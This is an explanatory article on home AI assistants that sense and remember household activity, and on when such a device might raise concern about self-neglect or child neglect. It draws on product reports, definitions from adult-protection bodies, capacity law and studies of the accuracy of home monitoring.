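# When home AI assistants should voice concern about a user's declining self-care or care of others

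## What home assistants can notice and how they can respond

A home assistant is an AI system in the home that continuously takes in sound, images or sensor data and can speak unprompted. Most people use one to play music, set timers and turn off lights, but it can also pick up a lot about how they live, such as whether they cook, how they sleep and whether they respond to reminders to take medicine. Sometimes this information suggests that a person has stopped looking after themselves or someone who depends on them. The assistant can then respond in several ways, including by staying silent.

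The *user* is the person whose conduct the assistant notices and whom it normally serves. *Voicing concern* means telling the user, unasked, what the assistant has noticed and why it may matter, and leaving the decision to them. *Disclosure* means passing an observation about the user to anyone else, such as a relative, the device's maker or an authority. An unwelcome remark may irritate or embarrass the user, but they can ignore it. Disclosure takes away their control over who knows, and they cannot undo it, so a reason that justifies voicing concern may not justify disclosure.

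### From wake words to sensors and memory

The smart speakers of the 2010s had microphones that ran all the time, but a small program on the device discarded any sound that didn't match the wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Google"). Only after a match did the speaker send a recording to the company's servers, where software turned it into text, matched the text to a command and returned an answer. If a user stopped eating, the system would at most have recorded fewer requests for kitchen timers.

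Manufacturers have since added sensors that work without a command, AI models that turn sensor data into descriptions, and memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. Amazon's current assistant, Alexa+, has all of these. Amazon introduced Omnisense, the sensor platform in its newer Echo speakers and displays, in September 2025 (MacRumors, *Amazon Unveils New Echo Speakers with Alexa+ AI and Omnisense Technology*, 2025). Amazon lists its inputs as audio, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar, an accelerometer, Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI) and, on the Echo Show displays, a 13-megapixel camera. CSI measures how a Wi-Fi signal changes as it crosses a room. Bodies reflect and absorb the signal, so a device can use these changes to detect that someone is present or moving without a camera.

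Amazon gives modest examples of what Omnisense is for. Alexa can start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, or give an unprompted alert that the garage door is unlocked after 10 p.m. AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, makes a slightly broader claim, that Alexa+ can "learn patterns of the home", but gives the same two examples. It also says there are more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide, though many will be older models without these sensors.

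On 28 October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced the Echo Studio with Home Camera, a speaker with a camera in its front. The owner can hold up a board game and ask for the rules, show it a cereal box to reorder, or check on the room from a phone. Kerns (2026), in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera*, called such uses contrived and pointed out that the best place for a speaker may give a poor view of the room. Popa (2026), in *Amazon puts a camera in Echo Studio so Alexa can see*, reported that a button turns off the microphones and camera, and that an indicator shows when a camera is sending images to the cloud. Amazon also announced a bedside clock that senses breathing by ultrasound if its owner opts in, and a large display whose camera works in the dark.

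Memory matters at least as much as sensing, because decline is a change over time. Alexa+ retains details that people tell it (Bonnett, 2026, *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*). Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told a conference audience that Alexa+ could confirm that nobody had fed the dog and recall which restaurants his daughter had wanted to try (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*). He also expects it to order groceries ahead for households that buy them regularly. Assistants are starting to receive health data too. In January, Amazon (2026) announced early access to a link between Alexa+ and Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring.

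Google has concentrated on cameras. In October 2025 it launched Gemini for Home to replace Google Assistant, which will disappear in summer 2027, according to *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* (Schenck, 2026). Google's launch post, *Gemini for Home*, describes the change as a move from recording to "interpreting and understanding". The new software writes a sentence about a delivery driver leaving a package on the porch, where an older camera sent the alert "person detected". Two other features are Home Brief, which summarizes the day's footage each evening, and Ask Home, which lets users search past video with plain-language questions. Google's sample queries include "What time did the kids get home?"

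According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, sound descriptions cover only a fixed list of non-verbal noises, including footsteps, breaking glass, a loud thud, and screaming or crying. The camera captures these sounds only after movement, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has triggered a recording. Some descriptions are wrong, so Google asks users to rate each one with a thumbs up or down. During 2026 the company added routines that start from what a camera picks up. The user describes an event in ordinary words, chooses which cameras to use, and decides what the system should do in response. "Anything your camera can see" can trigger a routine, according to Google, as quoted in Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. The November update added what Alexander (2026), in *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s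 new in Google Home*, calls smarter audio alerts.

A third large company, OpenAI, may follow. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was building a portable, screenless home speaker with a camera and other sensors. According to Horne's (2026) summary of the report, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, the device would also draw on personal information such as emails, and OpenAI wanted it to anticipate needs and become more proactive over time. OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil it in 2026 and sell it in 2027. In August, Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* still described the product as in development and subject to a legal dispute with Apple. OpenAI appears not to have announced the speaker by early December.

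### Ruth and Daniel

Two invented cases help to show what equipment like this could pick up.

Ruth is 74 and lives alone. She bought herself a smart display for the kitchen, a speaker for the bedroom and a camera for the hall. Since the summer she has stopped cooking. She leaves her post unopened and misses her medication several days a week. This may be *self-neglect*, or it may be something much less serious. Self-neglect is an adult's failure to meet their own basic needs, such as food, hygiene, medical care or safe housing, to a degree that threatens their health or safety.

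Daniel, the father of two small children, drinks most evenings, and the children increasingly go without supper. He has a display in his kitchen and a camera in the living room. The children are *dependents*, a term that covers any child and any adult who relies on the user for basic care. Daniel may be entitled to make his own decisions about drinking, but the children did not choose to miss meals.

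Today's products would detect only parts of both situations. Ruth's display would have a record of a run of unacknowledged medication reminders, a shrinking shopping list and a kitchen timer she no longer sets. Her hall camera would log the postman but probably not the letters left on the mat, because these cameras record events and a motionless pile of letters is not one. Daniel's camera might detect crying but would not identify the cause, and small children cry over toys as well as hunger.

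Most of the problems in the two homes are things left undone, such as cooking a meal, opening an envelope or putting supper on the table. To notice them, a system needs a record of what used to be normal and a reason to compare the present with it. Neither Amazon nor Google advertises this for meals or medicine, but adding it would not be a large step. Software that can tell a delivery driver from a neighbour could very likely tell a laid table from an empty one, and an assistant that remembers which restaurants a child wanted to try could keep count of suppers. Daniel could already try to write a camera routine that starts when a bottle appears on the living-room table. To call the result "neglect", an assistant would have to go beyond counting and make a judgement about a person's life.

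Neither company appears to sell a home assistant that tells a user, unasked, that they seem to be neglecting themselves or a child. The closest product is Bee, an Amazon wearable that listens to its owner's conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders. Amazon (2026) connected it to Alexa+ in October and says that Bee deletes audio after processing it. Amazon also says that Bee's Daily Insights feature points out trends in how the wearer is feeling and shifts in their relationships, and recommends goals. Telling someone that their mood has been sinking for weeks comes close to voicing concern. But the wearer chose a device meant to comment on their life, unlike someone who bought a speaker to listen to the radio.

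Current products also offer some help with medicine. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports that Gianmaria Visconti, a regional manager at Amazon, told reporters at the Japanese launch of Alexa+ that older people could use their voice to get help checking that they had taken their medicine and booking medical appointments. The user has to ask for this help, however, and Ruth has stopped asking.

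### Seven possible responses

An assistant that has noticed signs of trouble can respond in any of the following ways, listed from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | The assistant plays the radio when she asks and does not bring up the tablets | It sets his alarm and does not bring up supper |
| Answer if asked | She asks whether she took her tablets today, and it tells her that it has no record of it | He asks when the children last ate, and it tells him |
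| Mention a fact | It remarks that four reminders this week went unanswered | It remarks that it is eight o'clock and nobody has started supper |
| Voice concern | It adds that missing these tablets can be risky, and leaves the matter with her | It adds that this is the third such evening this week and the children may be hungry, and leaves the matter with him |
| Offer practical help | It offers to move the reminder, order ready meals or book a doctor's appointment | It offers to order food now, or to find a service that helps people cut down on drinking |
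| Tell a trusted contact | It messages the niece whom Ruth chose for this purpose | It messages the brother whom Daniel chose |
| Tell an authority | It reports to adult social services | It reports to child protection services |

A *trusted contact* is someone the user has chosen in advance to hear about serious signs. A relative or the person who paid for the device is not a trusted contact unless the user has chosen them.

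The first five responses keep the matter between the assistant and the user, provided that the user is the one asking and nobody else is listening. The last two disclose it to other people. The order of the first five is less exact than it looks in the table. An offer to put soup on the shopping list may feel gentler to Ruth than any remark about her health, but it rests on the same inference and makes it harder for her to see what the assistant has concluded. A bare fact can also be a reproach, even if nobody designed it as one. The garage alert is just a statement about a door, but "Nobody has started supper" is a reproach at eight in the evening in a house with two small children.

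Alexa+ and Gemini for Home mostly answer questions and mention facts, and neither voices concern. Panay's plan for automatic grocery ordering is a form of practical help, offered for convenience.

### Who else is in the home

Ruth lives alone and runs her own devices, so she fills every role. Most households are more complicated. The *account holder*, who set up the system and controls its settings, may not be the user. Crossland's *How carers can use Amazon Echo and other smart tech*, an October 2026 article for the British consumer group Which?, advises carers on equipping the home of someone they support. In such homes, the carer may well hold the account.

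Suppose Ruth's daughter, who lives in another town, had bought the cameras and set them up. Google makes its camera descriptions, Home Brief and video search available only to adults with administrator rights. The daughter would receive a summary of her mother's day every evening, and Ruth would receive nothing unless her daughter had made her an administrator too. Because of the permissions set when the daughter installed the app, Ruth's family would learn about her missed meals before anyone had spoken to her, and without anyone having decided that the missed meals were serious enough to pass on.

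In Daniel's home the same rules work in his favour. He is both user and account holder, so the system reports only to him. The children appear in the footage but cannot consult it, because Google bars child accounts from the camera routines, as Engadget notes, and the other camera features are for adults only. If the children are hungry, the only adult the assistant can tell is Daniel, who is responsible for feeding them.

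Other residents, such as a lodger or a grown-up son, may never have agreed to any of the device's settings. Yet Google's Familiar Faces feature lets an administrator search the video history for anyone in a library of known faces, and Schenck reports that Google extended the feature to a line of cheap Walmart cameras in November 2026. Visitors know the least about what the equipment does. Their activity can also be mistaken for a resident's, as when a neighbour cooks in Ruth's kitchen twice a week and it looks as though Ruth is cooking.

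They complicate speech as well. Anyone in the room can hear a speaker on a kitchen shelf. If the assistant brings up the tablets while Ruth's neighbour is at the table, it also discloses Ruth's medical affairs to the neighbour. Before it says anything personal, an assistant that has recognised Ruth also needs to establish that she is alone, or else put the message somewhere that only she will read it.

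## Self-neglect, chosen ways of living and decision-making capacity

Ruth's unanswered reminders and shrinking shopping list match the usual signs of self-neglect. They would look the same if she had lost interest in cooking and decided that her tablets weren't worth their side effects. Official definitions differ on whether those choices would count as self-neglect.

### Inability or choice

American federal rules define self-neglect as an inability to care for oneself. The definition appears in minimum standards for adult protective services (APS), which the Administration for Community Living (ACL), an agency for older and disabled people, published in the Federal Register (2024). APS are the state and local agencies that respond to reports of abuse, neglect and self-neglect among adults. Under ACL's definition, an adult must be unable to perform essential self-care tasks, such as obtaining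 food and medical care or managing money, because of a physical or mental impairment or diminished capacity. The inability must also create a serious risk of imminent harm to that person or someone else.

ACL added the harm requirement after commenters called its draft too broad. Others objected that the draft ignored people who knowingly choose to avoid doctors or live in dirty surroundings. ACL agreed that the difference between an informed, voluntary choice and an inability to care for oneself was "critical", and said that APS workers should presume that adults can choose how to live unless a court has found otherwise. States can still define self-neglect more broadly. eCFR's *Program administration*, in the text in force in August 2026, doesn't require them to copy the federal wording, but they may not narrow the group of adults who qualify for help.

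England's definition of self-neglect covers behaviour, whatever its cause. Under the government's *Care and support statutory guidance*, which councils follow when they apply the Care Act 2014, self-neglect includes hoarding and a wide range of failures to look after one's hygiene, health or surroundings. The person's ability to protect themselves matters when a council decides whether it must make a safeguarding enquiry, the formal process for protecting an adult at risk. The council must make one if the adult needs care and support and, because of those needs, cannot protect themselves. In cases of self-neglect, that depends on whether the person can still control their own behaviour. The guidance is under review, but the update history in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Care Act 2014* (2016), which runs to 30 October 2026, includes no change to the passage on self-neglect.

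These English duties also apply to adults who have capacity. Cumberland Safeguarding Adults Board (2024), a local body in north-west England, advises that the duty to assess applies even when an adult with capacity refuses the assessment. If Ruth has knowingly stopped taking her tablets, and no impairment caused the decision, she falls outside the American federal definition of self-neglect. In England the same conduct could count as self-neglect, although she could still refuse help.

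The English definition also lacks a threshold, as *Mapping and review of self-neglect policies and procedures from safeguarding adults boards* points out. Camden Council's *Self neglect*, written for social care staff in London, states that there is "no clear point at which lifestyle patterns become self neglect".

Medical writers also disagree about whether self-neglect can be a choice. Kaplan, in *Self-Neglect in Older Adults*, defines it as "inability or unwillingness" to meet basic needs, yet accepts that some older people have decided to live in a way that others find undesirable. NAPSA, the American association of APS programmes, takes the opposite view in the title of its 2021 presentation, *Self Neglect not a Lifestyle Choice*. Baruth and Lapid (2017), in *Capacity Determinations and Elder Self-Neglect*, measure self-care against a "culturally accepted standard". Devaraj, Rose and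 Abraham (2024), in *Nature, prevalence, and risk factors for self-neglect among older people*, a study from Vellore in South India, use a similar phrase and count intentional failures as self-neglect too. Such a standard compares people with their neighbours, so it may differ between Vellore and Chicago.

The Adult Protective Services Technical Assistance Resource Center's *An Overview of APS Self-Neglect Cases Using NAMRS Data* (2024) warns that the term "self-neglect" can sound like blame, when the failure often lies with the relatives, neighbours or services who might have helped. Some APS programmes now prefer to assess what a person needs rather than investigate the person.

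A home assistant can detect that meals have stopped, but its sensors alone cannot show whether the person is unable to cook, so they could not establish self-neglect in the American sense. In the English sense, the assistant could detect some of the behaviour without knowing whether the person still controls it.

### Signs a device could pick up

*Elder Self-Neglect* (2025), a research brief from the US National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA), lists poor hygiene, malnutrition, dehydration, untreated illness, unsanitary conditions, hoarding, isolation and refusal of help. NAPSA's *Signs of Self-Neglect* (2022) adds homes without heat, electricity or running water, and Kaplan adds unpaid bills and unfilled prescriptions. The table compares these signs with the sensors and records that home assistants have or could easily gain.

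| Sign | What a device could pick up | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Too little food or drink | Fewer kitchen sounds, timers and grocery orders | Meals eaten elsewhere, weight loss |
| Missed medicine | Unanswered reminders | Tablets taken without a reply, or stopped on a doctor's advice |
| Poor hygiene | Possibly less running water, or the same clothes on camera for days | Smell, skin sores, dental decay |
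| Dirty or cluttered rooms | Objects piling up in a camera's view | Rooms without a camera, mould, spoiled food |
| No heat or power | A cold reading from a linked thermostat, or a device that goes offline | Whether the cause is a fault or an unpaid bill |
| Unpaid bills | Very little, unless the user has linked email or banking | Most paper post |
| Untreated illness | Slower movement, broken sleep, a change in data from a health ring | The diagnosis, and whether a doctor already knows |
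| Isolation | Fewer visitors and calls through the device | A social life outside the home or on another phone |
| Refusal of help | Offers declined in the device's hearing | The person's reasons |

A device is best at tracking routines, such as meals, sleep and reminders, but these change for many harmless reasons. Sores, spoiled food and an untreated illness are stronger signs of decline, but it usually takes a visitor to discover them. NCEA notes that early signs can be too subtle to notice and that people with few social contacts may be diagnosed late. The strongest argument for letting a device look for decline is that some people have no visitors, so nobody else would see it.

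An assistant may accurately observe a problem that has a cause other than self-neglect. According to *Self-neglect*, guidance from the British safeguarding charity Thirtyone:eight, a dirty home can result from poor eyesight, physical illness or lack of money. A person may miss appointments because a partner controls their movements.

### How common it is, and what follows

NCEA, citing a 2021 systematic review, estimates that 18.4% to 29.1% of older people living in the community neglect themselves. Iriss, a Scottish organisation that supports social services, cautions in *An overview of self neglect* (2022) that studies give inconsistent figures because researchers define the condition differently, and that few studies cover the general population. Rates this high presumably include many mild cases.

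Adult Protective Services (APS) records include only people about whom someone has made a report. In the 2022 fiscal year, 54% of APS clients had an allegation of self-neglect, according to the APS Technical Assistance Resource Center, and the share ranged from 20% to 88% across states. Although someone had been worried enough to make a report, investigators substantiated only 46% of the self-neglect allegations and found 34% unsubstantiated. Texas investigates so many of these cases that it skews the totals.

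NCEA reports that low income, cognitive impairment, depression and few social ties are all associated with a higher risk of self-neglect. Researchers know much less about how self-neglect begins. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* found no study that had followed people from before its onset. Most of the evidence comes from case studies and from the files of services that met people after things had gone wrong. This makes it difficult to design a home assistant to recognise early decline, because nobody has established what early decline usually looks like.

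The best-known figures on mortality come from the Chicago Health and Aging Project. In *Elder Self-Neglect and Abuse and Mortality Risk in a Community-Dwelling Population* (JAMA, 2009), XinQi Dong and colleagues studied 9,318 residents of three adjacent neighbourhoods, aged 65 or over, between 1993 and 2005. Social services had received reports of self-neglect about 1,544 of them. Over a median follow-up of 6.9 years, 4,306 participants died. In the year after a report, the death rate was 5.82 times that of comparable participants without one (95% confidence interval 5.20 to 6.51). The ratio fell to 1.88 after the first year, so NCEA's summary of a sixfold increase in mortality fits only that year.

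The steep fall suggests that many reports came when the person was already very ill. An undiagnosed cancer could cause both the missed meals and the death. The researchers adjusted for differences in health, and the extra risk was not confined to people with the poorest cognitive or physical function, but this kind of study cannot show how many deaths better self-care would have prevented. Self-neglect would still be worth noticing even if it were only a marker of hidden disease. However, the ratio was measured in people whose condition had alarmed someone enough to make a report, so we can infer little from it about the risk to someone who has skipped a few meals.

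NCEA also links self-neglect to more hospital stays, nursing home placement and later financial exploitation. In *Elder Self-Neglect Is Associated With Increased Risk for Elder Abuse*, Dong, Simon and Evans (2013) followed participants in the same Chicago project who neglected themselves but had no concurrent report of abuse, and found that such reports were more likely later.

### Decision-making capacity

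*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Clinicians usually divide it into four abilities, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988. Suppose a doctor asks Ruth about her tablets for high blood pressure. She shows *understanding* if she can explain in her own words what they do and what may happen without them. She shows *appreciation* if she accepts that this applies to her, rather than insisting that the diagnosis belongs to another patient. *Reasoning* means comparing the options by what matters to her, for example by weighing fewer dizzy spells now without the tablets against a higher chance of a stroke later. She must also be able to *express a choice* and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it.

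In English law, an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity (Mental Capacity Act 2005). But Thirtyone:eight considers self-neglect a possible reason to check someone's capacity. Enfield Council's *Practice Guidance Self Neglect* directs staff to consider whether the person understands the effects of poor self-care or of refusing professional help, and to record their conclusion.

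Clinicians assess capacity one decision at a time because decisions differ in difficulty. Ruth might be able to decide whether to take a tablet but not whether to sell her house. According to Iriss, people who hoard can typically make decisions unrelated to the hoarding, even though they often see nothing wrong with it. Capacity also varies over time. Someone with an infection may be confused on Monday night and clear by Thursday, so an assessment on one day does not show what they could decide on another.

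Who decides whether a person has capacity depends on the country and the purpose. In the United States, doctors assess capacity for medical decisions, but ACL treats "diminished capacity" in its definition of self-neglect as a legal finding that only a court can make. An APS worker who has spent an hour in Ruth's kitchen has no authority to make that finding, and it would be strange to give her home assistant's inference more weight than the worker's judgment. Whether having capacity is enough to make interfering wrong is a separate question for the debate on paternalism.

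Some people pass a capacity interview but cannot look after themselves. Damage to the frontal lobes of the brain, or to the networks that connect them to other regions, can impair *executive function*, the abilities a person uses to start a task, keep track of its steps and change course when something goes wrong. Such a person may explain clearly why breakfast matters and how to make it, then sit in the kitchen without making it. George and Gilbert (2018), whose article appears in Swindon Safeguarding Partnership's *Self neglect list of online resources*, call this the frontal lobe paradox. The person can do well in the interview because a quiet conversation with an assessor provides the structure they lack when alone.

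The geriatrician Carmel Dyer and colleagues put executive function at the centre of a 2007 model of self-neglect based on more than 500 patients. In Taylor & Francis's summary, illness impairs executive function, which makes everyday tasks and decisions harder, and poor social support then turns the impairment into severe self-neglect. To test for this impairment, Naik and colleagues (2008) recommended asking patients to describe how they would do a task and then to do it.

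A home assistant has some of the evidence that an interview misses. If Ruth agrees every morning to take her tablets but still hasn't cleared the reminder by evening, the device has a record of the gap between plan and action that a doctor might never see. But the record doesn't explain the gap. Ruth may be unable to follow through, or she may be saying yes just to stop the device talking.

### Telling illness from eccentricity

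Doctors distinguish the likely causes largely by how quickly the change came and what other symptoms came with it. *Delirium* is confusion that develops over hours or days and tends to fluctuate. The person cannot keep their attention on a conversation, and the cause is often an infection, dehydration or a new medicine. It needs urgent medical care. *Dementia* usually develops over months or years, with losses of memory, planning or language that gradually interfere with daily life. *Depression* more often builds over weeks and brings low mood or a loss of pleasure, though in older people it can slow thinking so much that it resembles dementia. The three can also occur together.

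Hoarding is harder to classify. Clinicians look for lasting difficulty in parting with possessions, distress at the thought of doing so, and clutter that stops people from using their rooms. Hertfordshire Safeguarding Adults Board's *Hoarding* (2025) describes hoarded items as having little or no value "in the opinions of others", so its definition again depends partly on other people's standards. But it also requires that the clutter interfere with living space or daily activities. That test is more useful, since a room full of old newspapers may be an archive, but a blocked front door is dangerous regardless of what is blocking it.

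There is no diagnostic test for eccentricity. Baruth and Lapid advise clinicians to treat any condition that may be impairing capacity, such as depression or delirium, and to ask whether the person's present behaviour fits their earlier decisions. Avoiding doctors at 80 is consistent for a woman who has distrusted them for fifty years, but needs a different explanation in someone who never missed an appointment until this spring. Consistency cannot prove that someone is well, however, because they may have had an untreated illness for decades.

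For suspected self-neglect, *Medical Implications of Elder Abuse*, by Reyes-Ortiz, Burnett and colleagues, recommends a comprehensive geriatric assessment together with an assessment of capacity. The geriatric assessment covers physical illness, medicines, memory, mood, mobility and social support. A doctor can examine the patient, order blood tests, check whether a new prescription preceded the change, and ask a relative what the person was like five years ago. A home assistant normally lacks this information, but its dated records can help, because kitchen activity that stops over three days suggests a different illness from meals that dwindle over a year.

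Many people who neglect themselves may have no diagnosable condition. In the APS data for 2022, 42% of people with confirmed self-neglect had at least one diagnosed mental health condition, most often dementia, depression or a substance use disorder. This figure is rough because only some states reported these diagnoses. Kaplan also notes that some people with no particular medical problem neglect themselves for unclear reasons.

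### The person's own past and other people's standards

A system can look for change by comparing people with their own past or with what most people do. The two comparisons give wrong results in different homes.

A man whose wife died two months ago might live on toast, sleep in his armchair and leave the phone unanswered. This would be a sharp change for him, but few of his neighbours would find it odd. NAPSA lists a recent loss as a risk factor for self-neglect, so the change deserves attention, and whether he is slowly recovering or getting worse matters more than how he does in any single week. The device may also have the wrong baseline. If his wife did the cooking, its record of normal meals reflects her habits, and he may never have learned to cook.

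Grief can also affect medical decisions. Baruth and Lapid had earlier discussed a 55-year-old patient with complicated grief, a prolonged and disabling form of mourning, who refused treatment for stage II breast cancer. A clinician would want to know whether the refusal came from the patient's values or from the grief.

Suppose a woman with terminal cancer stops treatment after discussing it with her doctors. Within a month she hardly eats, takes only pain relief and stays in bed. Her behaviour follows from an informed choice, and loss of appetite is common near the end of life, but a system that compared her with her own past would register a sharp decline in almost every routine it tracks. Other people's standards wouldn't settle whether to voice concern either, since some of her relatives may think she should continue treatment. The deciding evidence is her conversation with her doctors,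 which may have taken place away from the device. An assistant that learned of her decision should stop raising missed meals, though new confusion or uncontrolled pain could still justify a question.

An ascetic lives in an unheated room, owns two sets of clothes and eats once a day. Most neighbours would see this as deprivation, but it is normal for him. Under a definition that relies on a culturally accepted standard, whether he is neglecting himself would depend on which culture the assessor had in mind, since many religious traditions honour fasting. ACL's definition would exclude him unless an impairment had left him unable to live otherwise. Comparing how he lives now with how he used to live is a better guide, and it would also reveal real trouble, such as a winter in which he stopped eating his one meal.

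A student who sleeps by day might eat cereal at four in the morning and open the curtains at dusk. Her hours differ from the social norm, even if she has kept them for years. If she started keeping them last month, they also differ from her own past habits, but the change could be due to depression, a night job or the end of exams. Neither difference shows self-neglect unless her health or safety is at risk.

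These cases suggest that a home assistant should compare how a person lives now mainly with how that person lived before. The device can measure this, and the standard does not require everyone to live like the average household. It works worst for people who were already in trouble when the device arrived. England's Care Act guidance includes a case study of two brothers with mild learning disabilities who stayed in the family home after their parents died. Rubbish built up in the house and garden, and fraudsters targeted the brothers. A system installed at that stage would have learned to treat the rubbish as normal. The assistant therefore also needs a fixed minimum standard, based on safety rather than taste, for dangers such as a blocked exit or a home without heat.

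Ruth's case is clearer than most because her habits changed only this summer, so she has departed from her own standards and not just other people's. Missing her tablets could also harm her health. But failing eyesight, depression, early dementia, a shortage of money or a decision she has told nobody about could each explain both the unopened letters and the missed doses. Her capacity to refuse the tablets is a separate matter, which the device's record does not show. The record is still a reason to ask her about the change, provided that the change is real and not a gap in the data.

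## How sure an assistant must be before it speaks

The change in Ruth's habits may be real, or a sensor may have a flat battery. Since an assistant cannot be certain which, it has to estimate how likely she is to be declining, and it needs a rule for how high that likelihood must be before it responds.

### From sensor readings to a judgement

A motion sensor in a kitchen detects only that something warm has moved. Software combines these readings into events, such as half an hour in the kitchen at breakfast time. For *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (2026), Fritz, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues put sensors in the homes of 48 people on low incomes, aged 54 to 94, in the north-western United States. Over about six months the system condensed 37 million readings into 1.2 million events and then into 4,719 alerts.

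To turn events into alerts, software needs a *baseline*, a record of what is usual for that person. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* describes a commercial system, Sensara, that sets one after two weeks. Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, compared each day with the ten days before it. A short baseline adapts quickly when someone's hours change, but gradual decline also becomes part of it. Ruth stopped cooking in the summer, so a system that looked back only ten days would by now treat an unused kitchen as normal. To detect the change in December, it would have to keep months of records about her and compare this month with last spring.

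The software then measures how far a day or a week differs from the baseline and sends an alert when the difference passes a set limit. One limit in Fritz and colleagues' system was 48 hours without anyone using a door. A stricter limit produces fewer alerts but misses more real trouble. *Remote Monitoring of Physiology in People Living With Dementia* estimated that, for blood pressure, temperature and similar readings taken at home, a loose limit would have produced an alert about every four days for the typical participant, and a stricter one about every fifteen.

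A departure from the baseline still has more than one possible explanation. Ruth's kitchen may be quiet because she is on holiday or because the sensor has failed. A guest can also make the kitchen seem in use when Ruth isn't using it, since a motion sensor does not identify who moved. Bijlani, Nilforooshan and Kouchaki (2022), in *An Unsupervised Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Approach for Adverse Health Conditions*, left out the time spent in kitchens, halls and living rooms because they could not distinguish patients from their carers. A carer interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* liked having sensors but found the data hard to interpret when more than one person was at home.

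An assistant can rule out some of these explanations itself. If every sensor went quiet on the same morning, Ruth has probably gone away or lost her Wi-Fi. If only the kitchen went quiet, a holiday is unlikely. Even if she is at home, the assistant still has to judge whether the quiet kitchen means she is in decline.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are in decline, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 40 people who are in decline and 95 who are not, and those 95 flags are *false alarms*. Only about 30% of the 135 flags are right, even though the detector classifies almost 90% of the 1,000 people correctly. Users who are not in decline outnumber those who are by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

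The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 are in decline. If 200 were, which is near the bottom of the NCEA's range for self-neglect among older people, two thirds of the flags would be right. If only 10 were, about 7% would be right. The same device with the same error rates therefore deserves more trust in a block of retirement flats than in a student hall.

A second warning sign can rule out most false alarms. Suppose the detector also monitors medication, with the same error rates, and that the two signs are independent. Then 32 of the 40 people correctly flagged receive a second flag, as do nine or ten of the 95 people flagged in error. About 77% of the people with two flags are therefore in decline.

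Independence here means that a person who is well and has one false flag is no more likely than anyone else to get another. Signals from one home rarely meet that condition. If Ruth spends a week with her niece, her kitchen goes quiet, her reminders go unanswered and her bed stays empty, so one trip produces three warning signs. Suppose that shared causes like this give 60% of the falsely flagged users a second false flag. With 32 true double flags and 57 false ones, a double flag would be right only 36% of the time. The second flag would have added about six percentage points, instead of the 47 it would add if the flags were independent.

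In data from 13 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, Mou and colleagues found that measures including sleep quality, vital signs and how unpredictably a person moved between rooms were more closely correlated on days their method flagged than on other days. They took this as support for the method because delirium disturbs several things at once. But a visitor or a bad cold could do the same, and the team had no diagnoses to check the flagged days against.

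The choice of software also affects which days are flagged. Mou and colleagues ran two detection methods on the same data and set both to flag about 15% of days. Of the days that at least one method flagged, both flagged between 0% and 40%, depending on the person. Evidence from outside the sensors, such as an uncollected prescription, would be more useful to an assistant than a second analysis of the same readings.

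### How well home monitoring performs

The events that matter can be much rarer than one in twenty in real homes. Bijlani and colleagues analysed 9,363 days of movement data from 15 people with dementia in England. Clinicians had recorded 31 urinary tract infections and 10 hospital admissions, equivalent to 0.44% of the days. The best-balanced method detected 84.3% of these events on average and flagged 5.1% of days. Each person averaged about 32 flags over 624 days, and only about 7% of them matched a recorded event.

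That 7% may be too low, because a flag could have been right about an illness that nobody recorded. Other features of the study make the method look better than it is. Bijlani and colleagues reported results for the settings that worked best on the same data, and counted a flag as correct if it fell anywhere from ten days before an event to seven days after it. They also included only people who had had at least one infection, so a wider group would probably produce a larger share of false alarms. They treated missing an illness as much worse than raising a needless alert. That is reasonable when alerts go to a clinical team, but less clearly so when a smart speaker raises them with the patient.

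Devices do much better when they look for one specific event. *Monitoring night-time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that uses door, motion and bed sensors to detect people leaving home at night. In 94 households over 365 nights, it produced 200 alerts, of which 91.2% were real departures. Yet 14.9% concerned routine outings, so the system could correctly detect a departure that wasn't a problem.

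The alerts in Fritz and colleagues' study come closest to what an assistant would need for Ruth. They covered eating, bathing, isolation, daytime rest and sleep, and compared each person with their own baseline. Each home produced almost four alerts a week, even though the system suppressed repeats of the same type within a week, and 93% needed no action. Someone can sleep badly and need no help, so the 93% is not a false-alarm rate. Health workers and nurses contacted participants 1,060 times and intervened 72 times, often with advice about rest, fluids or medicines. Six times, a nurse suggested calling a doctor the same day.

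Some participants complained that the alerts did not fit their lives. One said that "my pattern is different from others, and the system was not getting it". Another wanted the system to stop alerting a support person because the alerts were inaccurate and might alarm her. Even so, the 33 people who rated the system gave it an average of 8.68 out of 10, and participants most valued contact with the nurses and health workers.

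Vaguer signs are harder to detect. *Smart home-assisted anomaly detection system for older adults* cites an earlier model with F-scores of 0.12 for repeated activities, 0.095 for disturbed sleep and 0.688 for confusion. An F-score combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Another project reached 89.7% accuracy, but the researchers had to invent the abnormal events because their data contained no recorded health problems. None of these studies measured self-neglect, so the 80% and 10% in the worked example remain assumptions.

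### Descriptions and advice from AI models

Gemini's written descriptions can contain mistakes that a motion sensor could not make. When a reviewer's husband left the house with a shotgun, the alert called it a garden tool, according to The Verge. A 9to5Google reviewer found that the software switched to calling a leaf blower a rake halfway through the job. That reviewer considered most of the errors minor.

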